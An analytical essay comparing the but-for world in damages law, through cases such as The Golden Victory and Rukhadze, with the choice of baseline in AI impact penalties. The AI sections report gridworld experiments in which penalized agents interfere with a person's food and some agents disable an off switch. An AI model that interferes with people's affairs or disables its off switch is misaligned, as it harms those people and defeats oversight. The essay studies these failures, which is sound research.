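# The but-for world in damages law and the choice of baseline in AI impact penalties

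## What are courts and AI designers each comparing the world with?

The but-for world is the imagined world in which a legal wrong never took place. To work out compensation, courts compare the wronged person's actual position with the position that person would have had in the but-for world, and the shortfall is the loss. AI researchers make a similar comparison when they try to stop an AI system from disturbing things unrelated to its task. They compare the state of the world with a reference state, called the baseline, and subtract points from the system's score in proportion to the difference. In both fields the result depends on what goes into the imagined world, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on every fact about the real one.

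Teng (2026), in *Loss Counterfactuals*, gives an example in which A carelessly destroys B's bicycle, but C would have innocently destroyed it in the same way later that day. If B's position is compared with a world in which A took care and nothing else happened, B has lost a bicycle. If the imagined world also includes C's act, B has no bicycle there either, and so has lost nothing. The physical damage is the same in both cases. Teng calls this damage "candidate-loss" before it is compared with anything, and uses "loss" only for what remains after the comparison. On Teng's account, C's act usually counts if A can prove that it would have happened, though courts make exceptions.

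### The make-whole principle

A claimant brings a claim against a defendant. A wrong is a breach of a duty that the defendant owed. The duty may come from a contract or from the general law. Lawyers call the breach of a duty imposed by the general law a tort, and negligence is the most familiar example. Damages are the money that a court orders the defendant to pay.

Under the make-whole principle, damages should be the amount that puts the claimant, as far as money can, where they would have been without the wrong. Lawyers usually trace the principle to two Victorian judgments, both of which Teng quotes. In *Robinson v Harman* (1848), a dispute over a broken agreement to grant a lease, Baron Parke held that the claimant should be in the same situation "as if the contract had been performed". The usual authority for torts is the House of Lords' decision in *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Company*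 (1880), where Lord Blackburn described damages as the sum that would put the injured party in "the same position as he would have been in" without the wrong. Judges apply the same idea to trustees who break their duties.

*Livingstone* shows how much damages can depend on the imagined world. James Livingstone owned about an acre and a half near Airdrie, in Scotland, with miners' cottages on the surface and coal underneath. The coal company leased the coal under all the surrounding land, and everyone, including Livingstone, mistakenly believed that the lease also covered the coal under his plot. The company dug out his coal and cracked the cottages in the process. The first judge gave Livingstone the market value of the coal minus the cost of mining it. An appeal court reduced this to the royalty that the company paid for the neighbouring coal, plus the damage to the cottages, and the House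 of Lords upheld the reduction.

Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, reasoned that the plot was too small for Livingstone to have mined it himself. He could only have sold the coal in the ground to someone already working next door. Livingstone's own expert said he would have advised a sale at no less than £171 7s 6d, plus compensation for the cottages. The award was that sum plus £200 for the cottages. The Lords therefore valued the coal at what it was worth to Livingstone, given his plot, rather than what a better-placed owner might have earned from it. Lord Cairns added that nobody had taken the coal knowing it belonged to someone else.

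In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court, in *CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026), dealt with the claim of a child who suffered a severe brain injury at birth and has a life expectancy of 29 years. The child is the claimant, suing through her mother. The defendant is the trust that runs the hospital, and the wrong is its negligence at the birth, for which it accepted responsibility. The two sides agreed on much of the but-for world, in which she has a normal lifespan, passes school examinations, works until 68 and then draws a pension. They also agreed on £160,000 for the earnings she would lose up to the age of 29.

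The remaining claim was for the money she would have earned in the years of life she lost to the injury. The judges held, by four to one, that even a young child can recover damages for those years. They sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether she should have such an award and how large it should be. Any such award leaves out what she would probably have spent on living expenses, because the but-for world includes her costs as well as her income.

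American lawyers speak of the claimant's "rightful position". Marks (2009), in *Symmetrical Use of Universal Damages Principles*, treats the rule as common to tort and contract, and cites a 1994 federal appeals court statement that damages are meant "to put the victim where he would have been". Marks also points out that one principle can yield different sums. A court has to identify the wrong before it can work out what would have happened without it. In his example, a buyer pays $5,000 for a worthless watch that looks like a Rolex worth $10,000. If the wrong is a failure to deliver what the contract promised, the buyer in the but-for world owns a $10,000 watch. If the wrong is the lie that brought about the sale, and the buyer would otherwise have walked away, the buyer still has the $5,000.

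### A penalty for side effects

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. At each step, the agent receives the current state of its environment, takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more total reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume that one of the available actions is a noop, which stands for doing nothing and has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

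The problem is what the designer leaves out of the reward. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must get from one point to another as fast as possible, and a vase stands in the shortest path. If the reward covers only speed, the agent walks into the vase. The designer could add a rule about vases, but would need more rules for the other objects in that room and in the next.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how to treat everything else. Designers find the task part fairly easy to write, since the task is why they built the agent. The other part is harder because it has to anticipate everything that could go wrong beyond the task. Lindner and colleagues draw on earlier work to argue that people have already arranged most environments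 to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can roughly substitute for a list of what matters, although some large changes are improvements.

An impact penalty puts this shortcut into the reward. In the version of Krakovna and colleagues the agent receives, at each time step t,

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. The state that actually results is sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state for the same moment. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between those two states into a number, and the scale, β, sets how heavily that number weighs against the task.

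If a designer simply forbade an agent to make its starting state unreachable, the agent could never break eggs to make an omelette, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. A penalty lets the agent do some damage when the reward is large enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that walking round the vase loses the agent 1 point of reward, that making an omelette gains it 20, and that the deviation measure puts the broken vase and the broken eggs at 1 unit each, counted once. With β at 5, the agent goes round the vase, because a penalty of 5 outweighs a saving of 1, and it still makes the omelette, because 20 outweighs 5. With β at 0.5 it goes through the vase, and with β at 30 it does not make the omelette.

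An impact penalty also depends on how it measures deviation from the baseline. One measure, unreachability, is 1 minus the ease with which the agent could get from the actual state to the baseline state, where ease runs from 0 to 1. Once the agent has done anything irreversible, that ease is 0 and the penalty is at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages, over all possible states, how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, so the penalty can grow with the damage. A related measure, attainable utility, tracks changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

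### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues distinguish three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent was switched on, which stays fixed however long the agent runs. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one.

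A short example shows how the baselines differ. A room contains an unbroken vase and a plate of food. At step 1, the agent knocks over the vase. At step 2, a person eats the food, which they would have done whatever the agent did. At step 3, the agent walks to the door. The table leaves out the agent's position.

| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | vase broken, plate full | vase broken, plate empty | vase broken, plate empty |
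| Starting-state baseline | vase whole, plate full | vase whole, plate full | vase whole, plate full |
| Inaction baseline | vase whole, plate full | vase whole, plate empty | vase whole, plate empty |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | vase whole, plate full | vase broken, plate empty | vase broken, plate empty |

Suppose that every difference from the baseline adds to the penalty. With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase at all three steps and for the meal from step 2, though it had no part in the meal. It would score better by taking the plate away. With the inaction baseline, the agent is not penalized for the meal, since the person eats in the imagined world too, but it is still penalized for the vase at every step. With the stepwise inaction baseline, it is penalized for the vase only at step 1, because after that the broken vase is part of the baseline too.

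Later researchers have had to make the same choice. According to *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), *good* and *bad* are relative terms that mean something only in comparison with a reference state. The paper uses the stepwise inaction baseline because this baseline does not penalize an agent repeatedly for a single action or penalize it for doing nothing. But doing nothing may sometimes deserve a penalty. Lindner and colleagues note that if an agent is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing probably means a crash.

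Most of this work has used small test environments. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties on gridworlds, toy environments made of a few squares. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes impact measures as still limited to such relatively simple settings, because they need an environment whose state the agent can observe, and advanced agents often work in environments that can't be fully observed. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers studying agents built on language models have mostly looked at harmful effects during evaluation, for instance by running the agent with simulated tools. The penalties are worth studying here mainly because the designer has to write the comparison as a formula, whereas a judge can say "the position the claimant would have been in" and leave the details to the evidence.

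### Matching the parts

Teng divides loss into a currency, a comparator and a measure. The currency is the kind of thing a person can lose, such as money. Courts refuse to recognise some kinds of loss; English law, for example, does not let parents claim the cost of bringing up a healthy child. The comparator is what the court compares the actual world with, which for Teng is in principle the but-for world. The measure is the method of converting the difference into a sum of money. Lindner and colleagues divide an impact penalty into a deviation measure, a baseline and a scale. The two lists can be matched, though unevenly: currency with deviation measure, comparator with baseline, and measure with scale. This matching is new to this report, and neither Teng nor Lindner and colleagues propose it.

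The comparator in damages law corresponds most closely to the baseline in AI impact penalties. Each is a state of affairs compared with the actual one, and in both fields changing it can make the same broken object count fully or not at all. But the comparator concerns one claimant's position, while the baseline describes the agent's whole environment, including things nobody owns or cares about.

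The currency and the deviation measure both settle which differences count, but the deviation measure also produces a quantity, which in law is partly the job of the measure of damages. Its units would also seem odd to a lawyer. Relative reachability counts the states that the agent can no longer reach and does not measure whether anybody is worse off. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closer to the legal idea of loss. Its baseline is the world without the agent, and an agent does harm when it leaves the human designer with less value than that baseline would have given. The paper uses this comparison to define catastrophe, a threshold that a robot does not reach by knocking over a vase. The comparison would be hard to use as a training penalty because it requires a correct account of what the designer values, and designers turn to impact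 penalties when they cannot write one.

The analogy is loosest between measure and scale. A court can make a mistake when it converts a loss into pounds, because Livingstone's coal was worth some amount to him and an award could be too high or too low. β has no correct value of this kind. The designer adjusts it until the agent spares the vase and still cooks, and a value that suits one task may stop the agent from acting in another. Still, Teng treats the measure as separate from the loss, which exists before anyone prices it, and setting β to zero similarly removes the penalty without removing the damage.

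The most important difference is the purpose of the comparison. A court makes it after somebody has proved a wrong, and the money goes to the person who suffered. If C in Teng's example had innocently got to the bicycle first, C would have committed no wrong and B could have claimed nothing from C. An impact penalty requires no finding of fault. It applies to every action, harmful or harmless, and it influences the agent's choice before any damage occurs because the agent learns to expect it. The prospect of paying damages can also make people more careful, but a court can compensate B whether or not it has that effect. The penalty only lowers the agent's score, so the owner of any broken eggs receives nothing, and the agent will still break them if the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

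## Should the comparison be with the world before the act or the world without it?

People who say that a wrong has left them worse off may be comparing their position now with their position just before the wrong, which Teng calls a historical comparator. Or they may be comparing it with the position they would be in now if nobody had wronged them, which is a counterfactual comparator. English courts say they use the counterfactual comparator. In *Livingstone*, Lord Blackburn referred to the position the injured party "would have been in", rather than the position the party was in before the wrong.

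Suppose a careless driver injures a trainee electrician in March, a month before she would have qualified and doubled her pay. On a historical comparison, she has lost a trainee's wage. On a counterfactual comparison, she has lost a trainee's wage for a month and a qualified electrician's wage after that. The choice would matter even more to the child in the Sheffield hospital case, who had earned nothing before her injury and so would have no lost earnings on a historical comparison.

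Time also affects the comparators differently. The claimant's position on the day before the wrong is fixed. In the but-for world, prices rise, employers close and people retire, so the position the claimant would have had on the day of the hearing may be better or worse than the one they had on the day of the wrong. Teng describes counterfactual loss as "ambulatory" for this reason. The claimant's actual position can also change before the hearing, whichever comparator the court uses.

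### The Golden Victory

Judges have disagreed about how far the but-for world should change to reflect later events. The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Golden Strait Corporation v. Nippon Yusen Kubishka Kaisha* (2007), known as *The Golden Victory* after the ship. On 10 July 1998 Golden Strait agreed to hire out its tanker to Nippon Yusen (the charterer) for seven years, under a contract called a time charter. The charterer promised to pay a daily rate starting at $31,500, plus a share of its operating profits above the base rate. Clause 33 let either side cancel if war broke out between any two countries on a list that included the United States, the United Kingdom and Iraq.

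The charterer handed the ship back on 14 December 2001, though it had no right to do so before 6 December 2005. This was a repudiation, a refusal to go on with the contract. Three days later the owner accepted that the contract was over, and it then claimed damages. The two sides were still in arbitration, with the damages not yet worked out, when the Second Gulf War began on 20 March 2003. The arbitrator found that the charterer would have used clause 33 to cancel when the war began. He also found that in December 2001 a reasonably well-informed person would have thought such a war "merely a possibility".

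The owner could have found another charterer at the market rate, so its basic loss for each day was the contract rate minus the market rate. None of the judges questioned the usual rule that fixes the market rate at about the time the contract ends, because the owner can make a new contract then and, if it waits, takes the risk that the market will move. The judges disagreed about how many days of loss to count. By three to two, the House of Lords held that the owner could recover for the 15 months or so before the war and for nothing after it.

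Lord Scott, in the majority, reasoned that the owner had never been guaranteed four years, because a war could end its charter and would have done so. Lord Carswell relied on a 1903 case about a Welsh colliery. In October 1898 a water company had used a statutory power to stop the colliery from mining a seam it would have reached in about June 1900. The price of coal then rose, and the water company wanted to pay only what the coal would have fetched in 1898. The judges allowed the colliery the profit it could have made from mining, and told the arbitrator to use the price rise he already knew about. Lord Macnaghten asked, "Why should he guess when he can calculate?" The colliery was claiming statutory compensation rather than damages, but Lord Carswell thought the reasoning carried over. In 2007 it helped the party that had broken its contract, rather than the party that had lost out, as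 it had in 1903.

Lord Bingham and Lord Walker dissented and would have valued the charter as it stood in December 2001. Lord Bingham argued that the owner lost a contract with almost four years to run, and the arbitrator had found that a buyer of the ship would have priced the charter on that basis. If the charterer had paid damages promptly, the matter would have been over long before the war. He also relied on certainty, "a traditional strength and major selling point of English commercial law". If damages depend on what happens after the breach, neither side knows what the claim is worth, which makes it harder to settle. Lord Walker pointed out that nobody seems to have mentioned the war clause in the first round of the arbitration. The owner's own representative noticed it in January 2003, while reading through the charter line by line. For Lord Walker, this confirmed that shipping people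 in 2001 would have given the risk little or no weight.

Neither of them rejected the make-whole principle or called for a historical comparator. But valuing the charter on the day it was lost has much the same effect as using a historical comparator, because it measures the owner's loss against its position just before the breach and ignores later events.

Lord Brown, the third judge in the majority, replied with the opposite case, in which people in 2001 thought war quite likely but it never came. The dissenters would then have to reduce the damages for a risk that did not materialise. In an invented example, the owner loses $5,000 for each day of the charter, and people in December 2001 see a 40 per cent chance of war. Any war would begin on 20 March 2003, and the charterer would cancel as soon as it did.

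| | War begins in March 2003 | No war before December 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Days the charter would have lasted | 458 | 1,450 |
| Damages using events known at the hearing | $2.29 million | $7.25 million |
| Damages valued at the date of breach | $5.27 million | $5.27 million |

Valuation at breach gives the owner about $3 million too much if war comes and about $2 million too little if it does not. If the 40 per cent was right, these errors would cancel out over many such contracts. But a court has only one contract to value, and by the hearing it may know whether there was a war. In the real case, Lord Bingham would have deducted nothing for the chance of war, because he read "merely a possibility" as an outside chance that the market would have ignored. Lord Brown took the same words to mean only that the chance was below 50 per cent.

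Goldberg (2015), in *After the Golden Victory*, argues that there was never a conflict between certainty and compensation. He treats the contract as an asset whose value on the day of repudiation already reflects the chance of a war. On his view, an owner who is paid the fall in that value is fully compensated, whatever happens later. In Teng's terms, this changes the currency of the loss from the hire the owner would have received to the value of a contract that entitled it to hire. One difficulty is that, as Lord Scott recorded, counsel accepted that the owner could not in practice have sold its rights under the charter for a capital sum.

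If the aim is to put the owner where it would have been, the majority has the better argument, since the owner would not have had a charter after March 2003. The dissent is more persuasive about how parties behave before a hearing. A charterer that drags out the dispute may pay less than one that pays at once, because the prompt payer cannot ask for its money back when war breaks out. The owner's barrister raised this problem, and Lord Carswell answered that courts and arbitrators can make the parties proceed promptly.

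According to *The Compensatory Principle*, an academic article on the case and its aftermath, critics have fiercely attacked the majority for damaging commercial certainty. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless followed the majority in *Bunge v Nidera* in 2015, and extended the approach from long contracts to single sales. The sellers had cancelled a wheat contract too early, but later events would have prevented its performance anyway. The buyers had therefore lost nothing and received $5, according to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*. Later changes in the market price still do not count, so English law updates only some parts of the but-for world. Hill Dickinson's *Common law compensatory damages -v- contractual default clauses* (2026), a law firm's review of the decade since *Bunge*, still advises that courts can take later events into account.

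### Damage to property

Courts seem much less willing to include later events in the but-for world in property damage cases. Teng quotes *Burdis v Livsey*, a 2002 Court of Appeal decision, for the idea that the loss crystallises "at the moment of damage". On this view, B's loss is complete as soon as A destroys the bicycle, whatever would have happened to it later that day. The bicycle example may therefore be one of the exceptions that Teng allows for. In personal injury cases, by contrast, courts do take account of a later illness, as they did in *Jobling v Associated Dairies*.

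In *Damages without Loss*, Steel tests the idea with a case in which A carelessly destroys B's car at noon, but an unforeseeable earthquake would have destroyed it at noon anyway. Apparently, A must still pay the car's market value. Judges sometimes explain this by saying that B suffers an immediate loss. Steel thinks they are confusing damage with loss, because the car is in a bad condition but B is no worse off than if A had not destroyed it. He concludes that some damages that courts call compensatory do not compensate for loss, and he looks for other ways to justify them.

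The car and ship cases are hard to reconcile, because the war would have ended the charter just as surely as the earthquake would have destroyed the car. Steel mentions an explanation by the legal scholar Robert Stevens that may help. The shipowner never had a right to hire after the war began, and never would have had one, so the charterer could not have taken it away, whereas B did own a car at noon.

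Teng thinks one could describe the rule for damaged property in two ways. The rule may use a historical comparator, which is what B had just before the accident. Or it may use a curated counterfactual, a but-for world whose content a legal rule fixes regardless of what would really have happened. Here, that legal rule would leave out any later event that would have destroyed the car. The two descriptions usually lead to the same sum, but not always. Suppose the car had a market value of £10,000, and a collector would have bought it the next day for £12,000. Under the historical comparator, B has lost £10,000. Under a curated counterfactual that leaves out only later destruction, the collector still buys the car, so B has lost £12,000, unless some other limit on damages applies. Teng warns that a court that mistakes one for the other may ignore events it should have counted.

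### Interference and the sushi belt

The starting-state baseline in AI research is a historical comparator, so an agent can lose points for changes that people make, as with the plate of food in the earlier example. Lord Bingham's approach would have treated the charterer similarly, since the charterer would have paid for more than two and a half years of hire that the owner would have lost to the war anyway. The charterer could do nothing about the war, but an AI agent can often stop the changes around it, and losing points for them gives it a reason to do so. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

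They tested for it in a gridworld of a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves one square to the right after every action the agent takes. The belt carries a dish of sushi, which a hungry person will eat if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can walk around the sushi or step into the sushi's square, which takes the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps. The researchers wanted the agent to reach the goal and leave the sushi alone.

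If the baseline is the starting state, relative reachability, which averages how much harder each state has become to reach, gives the agent a reason to take the sushi off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which it is uneaten. The agent could reach such states at the start, so the penalty goes up. Taking the dish off the belt keeps the sushi from being eaten and avoids that part of the penalty. Both routes earn the same reward in the same time, so the agent scores higher on the route with the lower penalty.

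The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each state and corrects the estimates as the agent gains experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, making fewer and fewer random moves over the first 9,000 and none in the last 1,000. For every penalty, the researchers tried eight values of the scale β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that performed best over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a score hidden from the agent, on which 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant interference, and averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds.

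An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8, because it left the sushi alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline, agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0, worse than with no penalty, because they took the person's food away. With either the inaction baseline or the stepwise inaction baseline, agents came close to the best possible score under every penalty. In those baselines the person eats the sushi, so the agent is not penalized for letting that happen.

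Unreachability, which measures only how easily the agent could get back to the baseline state, did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline. In the sushi restaurant the agent cannot get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and cannot favour one route over another. The same insensitivity causes trouble in another of the gridworlds. There the agent has to push a box out of its way and should avoid pushing it into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good. Unreachability scored 0 in that gridworld with all three baselines, because it gave the maximum penalty for moving the box in any direction.

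The sushi result is an early proof of concept, and Krakovna and colleagues present it as one. Interfering took the agent no extra steps in this test, so even a small penalty could change its behavior. If the agent had needed several extra steps to reach the dish, it might have left the person's meal alone at a low β. But the researchers chose β to suit each penalty, and the starting-state versions still scored 0 at their best setting. The experiment also can't be run in a larger world without changes, because exact relative reachability requires comparing every state with every other. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) set the starting-state baseline aside because of interference, remarking that so much stagnation does not seem desirable in the real world. They do not add an experiment to support this argument.

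### The case for the starting state

The best argument for the starting-state baseline is an assumption behind impact penalties in general, that people have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If an unbroken vase stands in a busy corridor, people have probably been taking care to walk round it, so an agent that keeps it whole will be doing what they want without being told to. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar method from *Preferences implicit in the state of the world* (Shah and colleagues, 2019), which rewards an agent for avoiding side effects on the assumption that the starting state already reflects human preferences. They expect this method would lead the agent to interfere wherever things change by themselves.

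Two of their own results favour the starting state, though. In one gridworld, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, and every starting-state penalty worked well. The starting state contains a whole vase, so the agent has no reason to let it break. In another, the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reaches its goal. No agent with a starting-state penalty disabled the switch, probably because doing so is irreversible. Some agents with the inaction baseline did disable it, namely those with versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted only reductions in what the agent could reach or achieve.

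People arrange processes as well as objects, which weakens the argument. A restaurant puts sushi on a belt so that somebody will eat it, and an agent that preserves the dish defeats that purpose. The starting state is a better guide in a room where nothing should change except what the agent was asked to change. It becomes a worse guide the longer the agent runs, because other people will have caused more and more of the differences from the start.

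### Relying on a world nobody observes

Comparing with the world without the act keeps courts and AI designers from blaming someone for changes that would have happened anyway. The charterer does not pay for losses the war would have caused anyway, and the agent does not lose points for the meal. But nobody can observe the world without the act. The world before the act can be documented, since a shipowner can produce its charter and accounts from 2001 and a designer can record the state of a room when the agent starts. There is no such record of what the charterer would have done in March 2003 if it had still had the ship. The arbitrator had to rely on the charterer's own evidence that it would have cancelled, and the charterer stood to gain if he believed it. *The Golden Victory* was easy in this respect, because both sides accepted that answer by the time the case reached the House of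 Lords, but courts often have to decide what would have happened when the parties disagree.

For an AI system, the baseline covers its whole environment, so there is more to imagine. Naiff and Goel point out that even lifting a finger can affect the weather, and through it when a child is conceived and so who is born. They therefore suggest that an agent should count only the effects it can predict, which makes the baseline depend on how good the agent's predictions are. In the sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents a perfect model of what would follow from doing nothing. They left computing the baseline without such a model to future work.

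## What do courts put in the place of the wrong?

When courts imagine a world without the wrong, they usually assume that the defendant was still present but acted lawfully. If a careless driver swerves into an oncoming car, a court asks what would have happened if the driver had stayed in lane. Yelderman (2020), in *Damages for Privileged Harm*, points out that asking what would have happened if the driver had stayed at home would give the same answer here, because a driver who stays in lane harms nobody. The answers differ when the defendant would have done some harm even while obeying the law.

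A New Jersey court faced this problem in 1902, in *Jenkins v Pennsylvania Railroad*. The claimant complained that smoke and fumes from the railway had damaged his furnishings and made his home unfit to live in. The railway was free to produce as much smoke as careful running required, but he said it had produced more. If the but-for world has no railway, his house is clean and all the damage counts as loss. If it has a carefully run railway, the house is still somewhat smoky and he has lost only the difference. The court used the carefully run railway as its baseline and let the jury estimate how much of the damage came from carelessness, since nobody could "split up each smoke cloud into two".

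So a court has to decide what the defendant is doing in the but-for world. It may be obvious how to run a steam engine carefully, but many duties leave the defendant a choice of how to comply, and judges and scholars disagree about how a court should make that choice.

### Elimination and substitution

Glanville Williams, a legal scholar, argued in 1961 for elimination, in which a court removes the wrongful act from the facts and puts nothing in its place. He objected to "the invention of any other imaginary facts", however likely, because he thought inventing them led to wrong results. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law*, preferred substitution, in which the court replaces the wrongful act with something else. Teng also defends substitution and thinks English courts already practise it.

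Teng's main argument is that nobody can eliminate an act without putting another in its place. A person who did not catch the train to London did something else with the time. If a court takes away a driver's speeding, it is left with a driver going at a lawful speed, which is already a replacement, if a cautious one. Teng also argues that in some cases a court can't begin without choosing a substitute. Suppose a financial adviser carelessly recommends a bad investment to a client who was considering several. The court can't work out the client's loss until it decides what a careful adviser would have recommended and what the client would then have bought.

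Williams might answer that he only wanted to remove whatever made the conduct wrongful and leave everything else as it was. That is reasonable, but it still substitutes lawful conduct for the wrong, so the disagreement becomes how far the substitute may depart from what happened. Teng would let a speeding driver try to prove that, if he had not sped, he would have taken a short flight instead. For Teng, lawful driving is at most a presumption, which either side can rebut with evidence.

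The choice of substitute can decide a case. In an invented example, a driver is going 40 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. The car needs 36 metres to stop from 40 mph, 23 metres from 30 mph and 17 metres from 25 mph. For simplicity, the pedestrian's injuries are the same at any impact speed.

| What the driver does in the but-for world | What happens to the pedestrian there | Her loss |
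|---|---|---|
| Drives at 30 mph | The car hits her | None |
| Drives at 25 mph | The car stops in time | All her injuries |
| Takes a flight | She crosses safely | All her injuries |

The driver has done nothing wrong in any of these worlds, so the make-whole principle, as usually stated, does not determine which one the court should use.

### What the defendant would have done

Teng's answer is the would-have-happened counterfactual. Each side may allege what the defendant would have done instead of the wrong, and the court accepts whatever is more likely than not. If the pedestrian shows that this driver always drives at 25 on that street unless he is late, he drives at 25 in the but-for world and she recovers in full. Teng allows exceptions, such as excluding other people's wrongs, but calls them curated counterfactuals and wants courts to give a reason for each.

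Teng illustrates the rule with *Robbins v Bexley*, a 2013 Court of Appeal decision. A council had negligently failed to prune its poplar trees. In the past it had cut the crowns back harder than its duty required, which was evidence that it would have done so again. The but-for world therefore included the harder pruning, even though no one could have forced the council to do it. This could decide the case for a neighbour whose property only the harder pruning would have protected.

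Teng gives two reasons for a court to ask what would have happened instead of adopting a tidier assumption. The first is that the exercise resembles an experiment, in which a scientist tests whether one thing caused another by changing that thing and holding the rest fixed. Suppose that a wrong costs a gambler some money that he would otherwise have gambled away. If the court assumes that he does not gamble, it finds a loss, but one that a different man would have suffered. The second reason is that a fixed assumption always favours one kind of party. Here it would favour gamblers over the people who wrong them, and a court would have to justify that.

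Michael Pratt, a legal scholar whom Teng quotes, doubts that evidence can satisfy this rule. The defendant broke the duty, and Pratt thinks evidence about what actually happened cannot settle which of several lawful courses the defendant would have followed had he kept it. The court has to pick one, and Pratt argues that it should do so by "a principled correction to history" rather than pretend to have found a fact. Teng replies that courts routinely use probabilities to make findings about uncertain real events, and can treat imagined events the same way.

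Teng's argument is more convincing when the defendant had a habit. A council that has pruned its trees the same way for years would probably have pruned them that way again. Pratt's doubt has more force when the defendant broke the duty on purpose. If a man decided to cheat his employer, his past conduct may be very weak evidence of what he would have done if he had decided not to, because the decision to cheat is the most relevant thing anyone knows about him.

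### The smallest change

In March 2025 the UK Supreme Court decided *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners*, a case about a deliberate wrong of this kind. *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule* (Wilde, 2025) sets out the facts. Three men held senior positions in a business recovering assets for a dead billionaire's family. They owed the business fiduciary duties, which are duties of loyalty like those of a trustee or company director. After a falling-out, they disparaged the business to the family, resigned, and took over the recovery work themselves, using confidential information. The trial judge ordered them to pay $134 million, their net profit less 25 per cent for their work and skill.

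The business had chosen an account of profits instead of damages. This remedy makes a defendant hand over what he gained, whatever the claimant lost. The men still wanted the court to compare their profits with those of a but-for world. They argued that, if they had been loyal, they would have resigned before doing anything wrong, won the same contract and made the same money, so they should keep all of it. Failing that, they wanted half. The trial judge had found that, without any breach, the two sides would most likely have agreed on a deal that gave the men 50 per cent.

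The judges unanimously dismissed the appeal, but for different reasons. Lord Briggs, with whom three others agreed, thought the men owed the profits much as a borrower owes a debt, so it did not matter what they would have earned otherwise. Lord Leggatt, in the minority on this point, applied a but-for test. According to No5's *Case Digest April 2025 No. 8* (2025), a summary by a set of barristers, he held that the men would have made none of the profits without their breaches.

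The men said they would have made all of them. They and Lord Leggatt disagreed because they put different things in the place of the wrong. Lord Leggatt, as quoted by Teng, would alter the defendant's conduct only "to the minimum extent necessary to achieve compliance with the duty". If a motorist had a duty to drive at no more than 30 mph and drove at 40, the court should imagine him driving at 30, not 29. Likewise, it seems, the court should imagine the three men leaving the business opportunity alone, not resigning earlier to make the profit lawful.

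Under Lord Leggatt's approach, the pedestrian in the earlier example would recover nothing. The driver does 30 in the but-for world and still hits her, even if she can prove that he would have been doing 25. The answer is clear in her case because speeds lie on a scale and 30 is nearer to 40 than 25 is. Loyalty has no such scale, so the three men could argue that resigning a few weeks sooner is a smaller change than giving up a business opportunity worth more than $100 million. Teng points out that the smallest change will not always be obvious, and would keep Lord Leggatt's rule only as a presumption. Later courts don't have to follow his rule, because the majority decided the appeal on another basis.

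Wilde criticises the judges for treating two defences as one, that the defendant *could* have made the profit lawfully and that he *would* have. The first requires only that a lawful way existed, which he may never have thought of using. The second requires him to prove that he would have used it, and only this second defence belongs to a but-for test. The UK Supreme Court's official summary of the case, *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)*, describes the issue as whether the men "could" have made the same profit without a breach. But their main argument, as Lord Leggatt recorded it, was that they would have.

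Courts have been strict with fiduciaries since *Keech v Sandford* in 1726. A trustee held a lease for a child. When the lease was about to run out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, and the trustee took it for himself. The child would have lost the lease anyway, yet the Lord Chancellor ordered the trustee to hand it over along with any profits. Lord Leggatt's explanation was that a trustee who could keep the lease after a refusal might not try hard to get it renewed for the child. In *Rukhadze*, according to Teng, Lord Burrows likewise found good reasons of principle and policy for refusing to consider how a fiduciary might have made the profit lawfully.

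### The least the contract allowed

Contract law has an older rule that often gives the same result as Lord Leggatt's. If a contract gave the defendant several ways of performing it, the court assumes that the defendant would have chosen the one that gave the claimant the least. Lord Justice Scrutton illustrated this in 1933 with a lease that the landlord may end after seven, fourteen or twenty-one years. If the landlord wrongly evicts the tenant after five years, the tenant recovers damages for two more, because the landlord could have ended the lease at seven. Teng adds that the tenant gets no more even if the evidence shows the lease would have lasted ten years.

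In another of Teng's examples, a seller must deliver 10, 20 or 30 kilograms of apples and has paid a lot to have them all packed in 20-kilogram crates. The seller delivers nothing. The buyer would clearly have got 20 kilograms, but the court assumes 10. If the contract price was £2 a kilogram and the market price is now £3, the buyer has lost £20 but receives £10. Delivering 10 kilograms would also be more trouble for this seller than delivering 20, because someone would have to open a crate and repack the apples. So the rule can't rest on the idea that people do whatever is least trouble.

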